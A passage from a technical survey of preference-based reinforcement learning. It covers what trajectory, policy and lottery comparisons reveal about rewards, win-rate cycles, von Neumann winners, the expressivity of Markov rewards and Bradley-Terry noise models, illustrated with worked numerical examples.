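The difference $F = R_2 - cR_1$ is then a reward function under which all policies have the same expected return. No action has an advantage over any other, so the average of $F$ over next states is

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,F(s,a,s') = V_F(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V_F(s').$$

That is potential shaping with the potential $-V_F$, apart from how $F$ distributes reward among the next states.

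*Calculus on MDPs* proves a matching result about adding a term to the reward. The term preserves the order of policies for every original reward if and only if all policies are optimal when the term is the only reward. The paper also proves that if a term preserves the optimal policies for every original reward, it preserves the whole order.

The policy order can contain cardinal information, although each answer is only ordinal. In the task with two decisions, the person can compare stopping with a policy that goes and then turns left with probability $q$. The second policy returns $1.8q$ on average, so the two tie at $q = 5/9$. The return from stopping is therefore $5/9$ of the way from the worst run's return to the best run's.

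In the safe-or-risky example, the policy order shows only whether $b$ is above or below ½. That is enough to choose the best action here, but it would not be enough if the chance of winning changed.

### Lotteries over trajectories

If a person can judge arbitrary lotteries over trajectories, we can learn the exact value of $b$ from their preferences. We ask them to compare the safe run with a lottery that gives the winning run with probability $q$ and the losing run otherwise. The lottery's expected return is $q$, so they prefer it when $q$ exceeds $b$ and are indifferent when $q = b$.

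The algorithm can find this point by repeated halving. The first question uses $q = ½$, and its answer already determines the optimal action. If the person prefers the safe run, the next question uses $q = ¾$, and so on. Ten questions narrow $b$ to an interval of length $1/1024$.

The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied preferences over lotteries in their work on game theory. They assumed four things:

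- The person can rank any two lotteries, or call them equally good.
- The rankings are consistent: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

Under these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. The utility of any other outcome is then the probability $q$ at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $q$ and the worst with probability $1-q$. Utilities are unique up to adding a constant to all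 of them or multiplying them all by a positive constant.

Skalse and colleagues apply this to trajectories, with return as the utility. If two rewards produce the same preferences over lotteries, their returns satisfy $G_2 = cG_1 + d$ for a positive $c$. Multiplying the reward by $c$ multiplies the return by $c$, and potential shaping with a potential of $-d$ in all starting states adds $d$. They conclude in Theorem 3.12 that lottery preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions.

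These are the harmless changes from Theorem 3.11, so lotteries suffice. This also follows from the policy order, since a person who can judge all lotteries can judge the ones that policies produce. The table below shows which changes to the safe-or-risky example would alter the person's answers, starting from $b = 0.6$.

| Change to the reward | Trajectory order | Policy order | Lottery preferences |
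|---|---|---|---|
| Double all rewards | Same | Same | Same |
| Raise the safe reward to 0.9 | Same | Same | Different |
| Lower the safe reward to 0.3 | Same | Different | Different |
| Change win and loss from 1 and 0 to 3 and −2 | Same | Same | Different |
| Set both win and loss to 0.5 | Different | Same | Different |

The policy order changes only in the third row, where the optimal action changes. Lottery preferences also change with differences that don't affect this decision. For instance, when a win pays 3 and a loss pays −2, the person becomes indifferent at $q = 0.52$ instead of 0.6. The trajectory order stays the same in the third row but changes in the last row, where the optimal action stays the same. Therefore, neither the trajectory order nor the policy order can be computed from the other.

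### Showing a person a policy

Most people can learn very little about how a policy will turn out from a table that lists an action for each state. Showing them one random run of each policy doesn't solve this, because they are then comparing trajectories rather than policies.

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) assume that the reward combines $k$ known objectives, such as travel time, traffic and scenery. Each step earns a known amount on every objective, and the person has a hidden non-negative weight for each objective. A policy's value to the person is the weighted sum of its expected totals on the objectives. The person names the better of two policies if their values differ by more than a small $\varepsilon$, and otherwise reports that they are indistinguishable.

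Their algorithm first computes the best policy for each objective separately and asks the person to choose among them. The chosen policy becomes the benchmark. The algorithm then selects further policies whose totals differ as much as possible from those of the policies already selected. For each one, it searches for the probability $\alpha$ at which the person can't distinguish the policy from a mixture that follows the benchmark with probability $\alpha$ and does nothing otherwise. If the policy is better than the benchmark, the algorithm mixes the policy with doing nothing instead. Doing nothing scores 0 on every objective, so $\alpha$ measures the policy's value relative to the benchmark.

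Suppose the benchmark scores 4 for speed and 1 for scenery, a second policy scores 2 and 3, and the hidden weights are 3 and 1. The policies are worth 13 and 9 to the person, who is indifferent at $\alpha = 9/13$, or about 69%. The algorithm doesn't know the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, but it can solve

$$\tfrac{9}{13}\,(4w_1 + w_2) = 2w_1 + 3w_2,$$

which gives $w_1 = 3w_2$. That ratio is all it needs to compute the best policy.

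The algorithm needs on the order of $k \log(k/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, regardless of the number of states. With three objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 35, ignoring the constant factor and using base-2 logarithms. In one version of the algorithm, the loss compared with the best policy is at most on the order of $k^{13/6}\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$, so halving this bound requires answers eight times as precise. Shao and colleagues leave open whether this dependence on $\varepsilon$ can be improved.

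The saving comes from knowing the objectives. If each state-action pair were its own objective, the task with 20 states and 4 actions would have 80 objectives. The factor $k^{13/6}$ would then be about 13,000, and the guarantee would be useless unless the answers were extremely precise.

To make policies easier to judge, Shao and colleagues replace each one with at most $k+1$ trajectories that it can produce, each with a weight. The weighted average of their totals equals the policy's expected total on every objective. They compare, for example, a car route that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 3 hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour.

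A policy may produce an enormous number of possible runs, so the algorithm builds the short list one step at a time. It starts with the possible first steps, extends each by every possible next state, and reduces the list to $k+1$ entries before extending again. This reduction is possible because any weighted average of vectors with $k$ coordinates is also a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of them. Sampling runs at random would be simpler but could miss a rare crash that matters a great deal to the person.

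The short list preserves averages but not the chances of individual outcomes. Suppose there is one objective, and a policy returns 0, 4 and 10 with probabilities 30%, 40% and 30%, for an expected return of 4.6. A list with a 54% chance of 0 and a 46% chance of 10 has the same average, and so does one with a 90% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 10. Someone who judges by expected return is indifferent between these lists, but someone who dislikes risk may much prefer the second list. The guarantee therefore depends on the person judging by the weighted sum of the objectives.

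### Asking only when planning needs an answer

An algorithm can collect preferences while it plans. In 2013, Weng and Zanuttini introduced interactive value iteration, a version of value iteration that requests preference feedback only when it can't determine which of two actions is better. The algorithm is given the reward level that each action earns and the ranking of the levels, but not their numerical values. For each action, it therefore keeps a list of the expected discounted number of times each reward level will occur.

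To compare two actions, the algorithm first checks whether one is better at every rank. If neither is, it checks whether the person's earlier answers imply a preference. Each answer is a linear constraint on the unknown rewards, so a linear program can show whether one action is better under all rewards that remain possible. The algorithm asks the person only if both checks fail.

The questions compare bundles of rewards, for example whether receiving $r_1$ and $r_3$ is at least as good as receiving $r_2$ twice. If the three rewards are 0, $b$ and 1, the answer to this one question shows whether $1 \ge 2b$, which is enough to choose between the safe and risky options.

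*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* reports that Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions is polynomial in the size of the task, and tests three ways to reduce it. The first is to delay questions until the algorithm has evaluated all actions in a state, because a third action may turn out better than the two in doubt. The second is to ask the most informative questions first, such as those that divide a random sample of the remaining rewards most evenly. The third is to tolerate small errors in early rounds and gradually reduce the tolerance towards zero.

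The tests included a server-allocation task with 90 states and 10 actions, and a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through daily activities such as washing their hands. The average numbers of questions over 20 runs were:

| Method | Server allocation | Daily activities |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Waiting before asking | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also choosing informative questions first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
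| Also tolerating small early errors | 66.3 | 71.2 |

On random tasks with 300 states, 5 actions and 10 reward levels, the three changes together reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The number of reward levels mattered much more than the number of states. This makes sense, because fixing the lowest level at 0 and the highest at 1 leaves only eight unknown numbers, however many states there are. A task in which every action has its own unknown reward would need many more questions. The tests used randomly generated rewards, so the counts don't show how hard the questions would be for people.

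Lazzati and Metelli's framework covers comparisons of policies as well as runs. If the person stops answering early, Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule can still choose a policy for the rewards that the answers have not ruled out.

### When people misjudge probabilities

Everything so far assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but there is good evidence that they often don't. In experiments that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's fourth condition the preference should have stayed the same.

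Such distortions can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a person treats a 50% chance as if it were 42%. With $b = 0.45$, the risky action is better by 0.05, but the person prefers the safe one. The person makes this mistake for any $b$ between 0.42 and 0.5, and it lowers the expected return by up to 0.08. Asking about policies instead of lotteries doesn't help, because a policy with uncertain outcomes is a lottery too.

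Questions about bundles of rewards can be worded without probabilities, but they require that rewards add up in the person's judgment and that receiving several together makes sense. A traveller can imagine two pleasant rides and one bad one, but a patient can't both recover from an operation and die from it. The bundles in interactive value iteration also usually contain fractional numbers of rewards, because they are expected discounted counts.

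Another approach, the trade-off method, uses the same probability in every question, so that its distortion cancels. Let a coin toss decide between a good outcome and a poor one, and suppose the person gives the good side some unknown weight $w$ and the poor side $1-w$. Choose two poor outcomes, $y$ and the worse $y'$, and a good outcome $x_0$. Then find a better outcome $x_1$ such that "$x_0$ or $y$" is exactly as good as "$x_1$ or $y'$", and an outcome $x_2$ such that "$x_1$ or $y$" is exactly as good as "$x_2$ or $y'$". The two ties mean that

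$$w\,[G(x_1) - G(x_0)] = (1-w)\,[G(y) - G(y')] = w\,[G(x_2) - G(x_1)].$$

The steps from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and from $x_1$ to $x_2$ are therefore equal, whatever $w$ is. Further steps produce a scale of returns, which the algorithm can combine with the true transition probabilities, so the person never has to judge how much a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash should count. This only works if there are enough outcomes to produce the ties, and the three in the original safe-or-risky example are too few.

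## Judging policies by sampled trajectories, and preferences that no reward expresses

There is a common shortcut that avoids showing a person a whole policy. The developer runs each of two policies once, asks which run was better, repeats this many times and counts the wins. A policy's win rate against another is the share of pairs it wins, with a tie counted as half a win:

$$W(\pi,\pi') = \Pr(G > G') + \tfrac12 \Pr(G = G').$$

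Here $G$ and $G'$ are the returns of a run of $\pi$ and a run of $\pi'$. An algorithm that knows the environment and the trajectory order can calculate every win rate without more feedback. It therefore can't use win rates to find an optimal policy when the trajectory order is insufficient.

### Winning more often with a lower expected return

Suppose the safe action always gives a reward of 0.1, and the risky action gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky action's expected return is 0.4, four times the safe action's. But the safe run is better whenever the risky run gets 0, so the safe action wins 60% of the pairs. A developer who adopts the policy with more wins gives up 0.3 in expected return per episode.

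If the risky action wins with probability $q$, its win rate against the safe action is $q$, whatever the safe payment $b$ is. Counting wins favours the risky action when $q$ is above ½, but its expected return is higher when $q$ is above $b$, so counting wins in effect replaces the unknown $b$ with ½.

In some tasks the two standards agree. If only two returns are possible and the policies reach the higher one with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the win rate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p - p')$, so the policy with the higher expected return also wins more often. A policy that is at least as good as another at every rank never wins less than half the time against it. This applies to an optimal policy in a deterministic environment, because it gets the best available return from each starting state.

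### Cycles

With three policies, the win rate may not even produce a ranking. Let each of three actions lead to one of three equally likely returns:

| Action | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs, because A's returns of 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, and A's 9 beats all three of B's returns. B likewise beats C in five of nine pairs, and C beats A in five of nine. So for each action, there is another that beats it more often than not.

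The expected returns are equal here, but the cycle doesn't depend on that. If A's best return rises from 9 to 90, its expected return becomes 32, but C still beats it in five of the nine pairs.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved that noiseless comparisons can produce such a cycle in a Markov decision process (their Proposition 1). Their example has a single decision with three actions, here called X, Y and Z:

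| Action | Possible returns | Expected return | Wins against |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (20%) or 0.01 (80%) | 0.208 | Z, in 52% of pairs |
| Y | 0.02 | 0.02 | X, in 80% of pairs |
| Z | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.3 | Y, in 60% of pairs |

Z is the unique optimal policy by expected return, although Xu and colleagues describe the result as the lack of one. The result is that there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time.

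To escape the problem, they assume that a policy with a higher expected return also wins more often, by a margin at least proportional to the difference. For some constant $C_0 > 0$, whenever $\pi_1$ has a higher value than $\pi_2$ from a state $s$,

$$W_s(\pi_1,\pi_2) - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; C_0\left[V_{\pi_1}(s) - V_{\pi_2}(s)\right].$$

The optimal policy then beats every policy with a lower value. Their Proposition 2 covers two cases in which the assumption holds. In the first, the environment is deterministic. In the second, the person makes random mistakes, and the margin by which they favour one trajectory over another is proportional to the difference in return.

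Suppose a person picks the better of two runs with probability ½ plus half the difference in return. In the choice between a sure 0.1 and a 0.4 chance of 1, they prefer a winning run to the safe run 95% of the time and a losing run to the safe run 45% of the time. The risky action, which has the higher expected return, now wins $0.4 \cdot 0.95 + 0.6 \cdot 0.45 = 65\%$ of comparisons. Because the choice probability is linear in the difference in return, the win rate is always ½ plus half the difference in expected return. A judge who always picked the run with the higher return would violate the assumption and prefer the risky action only 40% of the time.

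Xu and colleagues also say that their assumption holds under common models in which the probability of a preference is an S-shaped function of a difference in value. This is true if the difference is between the values of whole policies. If it is between the values of single trajectories and the curve is steep enough, the judgments are almost noiseless and the preferences form the cycle again.

Under their assumption, Xu and colleagues work backwards from the last step and find the best action in each state by repeatedly comparing sampled runs. With a further condition that keeps the preferences consistent, they need on the order of $H^2|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. Here $|S|$ counts the states at all steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss when the highest possible return is 1. For 10 steps, 20 states per step, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the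 formula gives about 8 million comparisons, whereas at most 600 were needed when comparisons were noiseless and outcomes were deterministic.

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published a summary of its reviews. The meta-reviewer who wrote the summary recommended acceptance but objected to treating comparisons of trajectories as votes on policies. In the meta-reviewer's view, such comparisons are for learning about the reward, which then determines the values of the policies. This would make Proposition 1 less interesting, because the cycle comes from how the comparisons are counted.

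The objection is sound, but reading the answers as evidence about the reward doesn't identify the best action here either, because the answers give only the order of the five returns. Raising the return of 1 to 10 keeps this order and makes X best, while raising the return of 0.02 to 0.49 keeps it and makes Y best.

### Training a policy on comparisons alone

In a single-author draft dated November 2026, Yu worked out what happens when a learning algorithm uses win rates without fitting a reward model.

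The algorithm starts a group of runs from the same initial state. At chosen times, a judge compares every pair of runs still in progress by what happens from then on. An action's score is its run's average result in these comparisons, with $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 for a tie. The algorithm makes actions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of training algorithms, weight each such change by $G_t$, the discounted return from time $t$ onwards. Yu's Theorem 1 shows that comparisons replace this weight, on average, with

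$$c_t\,u_t(G_t), \qquad u_t(x) = \Pr(G'_t < x) - \Pr(G'_t > x).$$

Here $G'_t$ is the return of another run of the current policy that is still in progress at time $t$, and $c_t$ is the probability that the group contains at least one such run. The policy therefore learns from how often a return beats those of its other runs. Returns of $-1$ and $-20$ count almost the same if both lose to every other return. The update at each time step improves the win rate for that step, and Yu notes that these separate improvements need not optimize any single objective.

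In deterministic environments, Yu's Proposition 6 gives three guarantees for policies that store separate action probabilities for each state and time:

- If the policy makes no random choices after the present step, the update ranks the available actions in the order of their true values.
- An optimal deterministic policy is stable. If a little probability moves to a worse action on its path, the update pushes it back.
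- A deterministic policy that a change of action on its own path would improve is unstable. Once the better action has some probability, the update increases it.

The first guarantee fails when the policy's later choices are random. In the task with two decisions, stopping returns 1, while going returns 1.8 after a left turn and 0 after a right turn. If the policy turns left 52% of the time, going returns 0.936 on average, less than stopping, but beats it in 52% of pairs, so the update favours going. Here the mistake corrects itself, because the update also makes left turns more frequent. In 300 random deterministic environments with fully random policies, the update ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (2.1%) in the wrong order.

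The guarantees also don't cover a policy that would not improve with any change along its own path. One example is "stop, and turn right in the second state". Ordinary policy-gradient methods also get stuck at this policy.

When outcomes are random, the update can move to a worse policy and stay there. In Yu's Proposition 3, one action always returns 0, and another returns 1 with probability 0.9 and $-20$ otherwise. The second action returns $-1.1$ on average but wins 90% of the comparisons, so the update favours it. In the cycle of A, B and C, no single action is stable, because the update favours whichever action beats the current one.

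Yu tested this failure on a choice among five actions, one of which won often but lost heavily. In all 20 training runs, the comparison method settled on an action with a lower average reward than the best one. GRPO, a widely used method, did the same. It uses numerical rewards but divides them by their standard deviation within each group. In a group of eight, this limits any single loss to less than three standard deviations, however large the loss is. A version that used the rewards without dividing them chose the best action in all 20 runs.

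The main experiments used simulated control tasks, with comparisons computed from the true returns. These are average final scores over ten training runs on three of the tasks: landing a spacecraft, hopping on one leg, and running on two legs.

| Training signal | Landing | Hopping | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at each step | 262 | 1,881 | 1,481 |
| The same, with a learned correction for the state | 258 | 2,114 | 2,196 |
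| Reward model fitted to the same comparisons | 205 | 1,827 | 2,371 |
| Comparisons of whole runs | 102 | 2,564 | 1,310 |
| True rewards, with the standard algorithm PPO | 235 | 1,761 | 4,488 |

(PPO trained for 3 million steps on the landing task, the other methods for 2 million.)

The correction in the second row is needed because two runs may be in different states when the judge compares them, and the one in the better state has a head start. A second network predicts the result from the two states alone, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction. This reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

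On the running task, even the corrected method reached only half of PPO's score. Most of the differences on the hopping task were within the variation between training runs. Yu also compared the basic method with GRPO and found no significant difference on any of four tasks, but could show that the two were equivalent to within 10% only on the landing task. The reward model did worse on landing, reproducing only about 70% of the comparisons.

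Without the correction, the number of comparisons could be much smaller. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the full number of comparisons and kept 99% of the running score. Comparing one random pair per run at every step used about 15% and kept 81%.

In the landing experiment with a language model as the judge, the spacecraft also had to land on the left half of the pad, a condition missing from the original reward. In the first attempt, every run crashed throughout training because the judge's descriptions left out speed and leg contact. With better descriptions, 99% of the runs that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all runs landed, compared with 92% under error-free comparisons. Yu had planned to extend the experiment only if the landing rate reached 80%, so it stopped after five training runs.

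### The von Neumann winner

When win rates form a cycle, no single policy beats all the others, but a random mixture can avoid losing to any of them. In the first cycle, choose A, B or C with equal probability. Against A, this mixture meets one equal opponent, one that wins 4/9 of the time and one that wins 5/9, so its win rate is

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac49 + \tfrac59\right) = \tfrac12.$$

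The same holds against B and C. A policy $\pi^\star$ that no other policy beats more than half the time is called a von Neumann winner:

$$W(\pi^\star,\pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

This solution, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, always exists because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and the player with the preferred run wins. Wang and colleagues adopt it for preferences that may not fit any reward, and cite experiments in which people's preferences were circular. They also cite a result that it is the only solution with two consistency properties from voting theory, one for merging groups of voters and one for adding similar options.

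If there is a hidden reward, the von Neumann winner's expected return can fall well short of the best policy's. Given a choice between a sure 0.1 and a 0.4 chance of 1, it always chooses the sure 0.1. In the earlier example, it chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 5/21, 1/21 and 15/21, for an expected return of about 0.265, while Z alone returns 0.3. If A's best return in the first cycle is 90, the equal mixture is still the von Neumann winner, but its expected return is 14, less than half of A's 32.

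Wang and colleagues point out that with a hidden reward and deterministic transitions, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy. Being a von Neumann winner and being optimal are also compatible, as with pairwise win rates, when only two returns are possible or when one policy is best at every rank.

A designer can't generally reproduce the winning mixture by choosing a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no reward on single steps makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If that mixture is optimal, so is each action in it and every other mixture of those actions.

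Xu and colleagues left von Neumann winners aside because finding one usually requires handling an exponential number of policies. Wang and colleagues avoid this by turning the problem into a game between two players, each of whom controls and sees only their own copy of the environment. At the end, each player's reward is the probability that a person prefers their trajectory to the other player's. If neither player can do better by changing their policy, both policies are von Neumann winners (Proposition 11).

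The game is easiest to solve when people judge only the final state, as they might judge a cleaned kitchen. Each player then runs a learning algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm's average reward is guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. When two such algorithms play each other long enough, both must be close to an optimal strategy.

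With finitely many states and actions, the number of episodes and comparisons is on the order of $|S|^2|A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the remaining distance from equilibrium. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 160 million. Most of these are needed to learn the environment and the preferences by trial. If both are known, the game can be solved as a linear program of moderate size, because the chance of ending in each final state is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

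For judgments of entire trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an algorithm that keeps a set of models compatible with the data and explores using the most optimistic one. Their theorem for this case bounds the amount of data needed but not the computing time.

### Optimal policies without a hidden reward

A person may have consistent preferences about lotteries even though no reward produces them. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that, in tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, there is still a policy that is best after every history that can occur if the ranking of lotteries over trajectories meets three conditions (Theorem 15). The first two, which von Neumann and Morgenstern also require, are that the ranking is complete and consistent. The third weakens their condition on mixing. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then mixing A with any other lottery is at least as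 good as mixing B with that lottery in the same proportions.

Under these conditions, some deterministic policy is optimal. The conditions allow a strict preference to become a tie after mixing, and they don't require any mixture of a better and a worse lottery to be exactly as good as a lottery ranked between them.

The proof uses the same backward induction as when outcomes are certain. After any history, a policy produces a mixture of the lotteries that follow each possible next step. By the third condition, replacing each lottery with the best available continuation can't make the mixture worse. The theorem also shows that a policy is optimal if, after every history, following it is at least as good as taking any other action once and then following it.

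Without the third condition, the best plan can change along the way. In a simplified version of a counterexample by Colaço Carr and colleagues, the agent may press a button after a coin toss. Before the toss, the person wants as few presses as possible, so the best plan leaves the button alone even after heads. Once heads has come up, however, they prefer a press. No policy is best at both points, although the person can rank all lotteries consistently.

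Their example of a goal that no reward expresses uses a second criterion only to break ties. Suppose a delivery company wants the lowest possible risk of a crash and, among equally safe policies, the shortest average time. A fast, safe delivery is best, a slow, safe one comes next, and a crash is worst. A mixture of the fast delivery and a crash is worse than the slow delivery if it includes any chance of a crash and better if it includes none, so no mixture is exactly as good as the slow delivery.

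A reward would produce such a mixture. If the reward is 1 for the fast delivery, 0.999 for the slow one and 0 for the crash, a mixture with a crash risk of one in a thousand is exactly as good as the slow delivery, and a mixture with a smaller risk is better. Moving 0.999 closer to 1 only reduces the risk the company would accept.

In a single environment, however, a reward can lead to the right policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so their crash risks have a smallest non-zero difference. If that difference is one in a thousand and no policy saves more than 5 hours over another, then any penalty above 5,000 hours per crash makes the company's preferred policies optimal.

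A more general argument combines two results. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that under their three conditions, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only certain "optimal actions" after each possible history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that for any choice of optimal actions in each state, some reward makes exactly those actions optimal, for instance one that gives 0 for an optimal action and $-1$ for any other. So if the state records the full history, some reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the person's preferences. That reward may rank the inferior policies differently, and to build it this way, a designer must already know which actions are optimal.

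### Orders that no Markov reward can produce

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, which usually don't record the full history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies and a partial order on trajectories. For each, it proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, although many do.

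*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two of the counterexamples, both with two states and two actions. In one, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. An agent that takes the second action in the left state never reaches the right state, so its action there can't affect its expected return. Another policy therefore always ties with the acceptable one.

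In the other counterexample, the two acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. If both are optimal and the agent visits both states, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is optimal too. Adding information to the state can make this preference expressible as a reward. For example, if the agent visits the states in turn and the second state records the first action, a reward can penalise repeating that action.

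The diner's ranking of fish and steak dinners is an example of a trajectory preference that no Markov reward fits unless the state records the dish.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given environment or determine that none exists. For a list of preferences between specific policies, a linear program is enough, as in interactive value iteration, because each preference is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

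For example, suppose a person prefers choosing between two actions with a fair coin to always taking either one. Under any Markov reward, the expected return of using the coin is the average of the two actions' expected returns, so it can't be higher than both. No Markov reward can therefore express this preference.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only policies whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone. Here are four goals that these methods can express:

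| Goal | A method that fits | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Match the wine to the dish | Reward machine | A small memory changes which reward applies |
| Visit the depot before the customer | Linear temporal logic | A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies a formula |
| Vary the choice of action | Regularised reinforcement learning | A term that depends on the action probabilities modifies the reward |
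| Safety first, then speed | Ranking of trajectory lotteries | The order is given directly, without a number for each policy |

Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, linear temporal logic and regularised reinforcement learning can each express tasks that the other two can't, so none of them is the best choice for every task.

No method in the comparison is more expressive than ranking policies directly, because every method ranks policies in some way and a direct ranking can be any complete and consistent order. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

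If a person can rank policies in any order, one comparison can be inferred from others only by transitivity. Finding the best of $N$ deterministic policies then takes $N - 1$ comparisons, so policy iteration no longer reduces the number needed. If the person also ranks randomised policies, there may be no best one. For example, they may want the agent to take a risk with as high a probability as possible, short of certainty.

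## Comparisons with random errors and comparisons by regret

Random mistakes can make comparisons more informative, provided that they become rarer in a known way as the difference in return grows.

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, also called Boltzmann noise. It gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}.$$

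The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks either option with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

With $\beta = 2$ in the safe-or-risky example, the person prefers the winning run (return 1) to the losing run (return 0) in 88.1% of trials. They prefer the safe run to the losing run in 64.6% of trials if $b = 0.3$ and in 80.2% if $b = 0.7$. The three runs have the same order for both values of $b$, but the frequencies differ.

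To recover $b$, we solve the formula for the difference in return:

$$\ln \frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{1 - P(1 \succ 2)} = \beta\,(G_1 - G_2).$$

For $b = 0.3$, the left-hand side is 0.6 for the safe run against the loss and 2 for the win against the loss. The safe run is therefore $0.6/2 = 0.3$ of the way from the loss to the win. The algorithm can compute this fraction without knowing $\beta$, because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward.

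### What the frequencies determine

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.8 that Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step exactly when $\beta$ is known. A person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the step's reward directly.

Their Theorem 3.9 covers complete runs from a starting state. There is no empty run to compare with, so the frequencies depend only on differences between returns, and adding 5 to every return doesn't change them. The comparisons determine the reward up to two of the harmless changes from Theorem 3.11: potential shaping with the same potential at all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions. Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs are therefore enough to compute optimal policies in every fixed environment, including those where noiseless comparisons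 fail.

The result for fragments depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. Knox and colleagues point out that if both fragments always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both returns equally, so it doesn't affect how often each fragment is preferred. But it can change the optimal policy. Suppose each step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every reward, each step has a reward of 1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. In grid tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, they found that learning from return-based comparisons did catastrophically badly until they added a stopgap for this problem.

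### Too many errors and too few

The theorems assume infinitely many answers. With finite data, the number of answers needed depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose $b$ is either 0.45 or 0.55 and the algorithm knows $\beta$. The last column shows roughly how many comparisons of the safe run with the losing run it takes to separate each case from $b = 0.5$ by two standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Safe run preferred if $b = 0.45$ | Safe run preferred if $b = 0.55$ | Comparisons needed |
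|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 160,000 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 75.0% | 2,000 |
| 5 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 900 |
| 20 | 99.988% | 99.998% | 88,000 |

The answers are nearly random at $\beta = 0.2$. When $\beta = 20$, any information beyond the order of the options comes from mistakes, which almost never happen. In the limit as $\beta \to \infty$, there are no mistakes, so every frequency is 100% and the answers show only the order.

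The repeated answers must also be independent, because someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it 2,000 times gives no more information than if they had answered once. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own extension to rankings of many items, which assumes that one person can independently rank many copies of the same two items.

### When the error formula is wrong

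An algorithm that assumes the wrong formula will get the wrong $b$. Suppose the person follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 2$ and $b = 0.3$, but the algorithm assumes that the frequency rises in a straight line with the difference in return. It computes

$$b = \frac{64.6 - 50}{88.1 - 50} \approx 0.38.$$

If the risky action wins 35% of the time, it is the better choice, but the algorithm chooses the safe action. In this case, a third comparison reveals the mistake. The person prefers the win to the safe run in 80.2% of trials, from which the algorithm infers a gap of 0.79. The two gaps should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.17.

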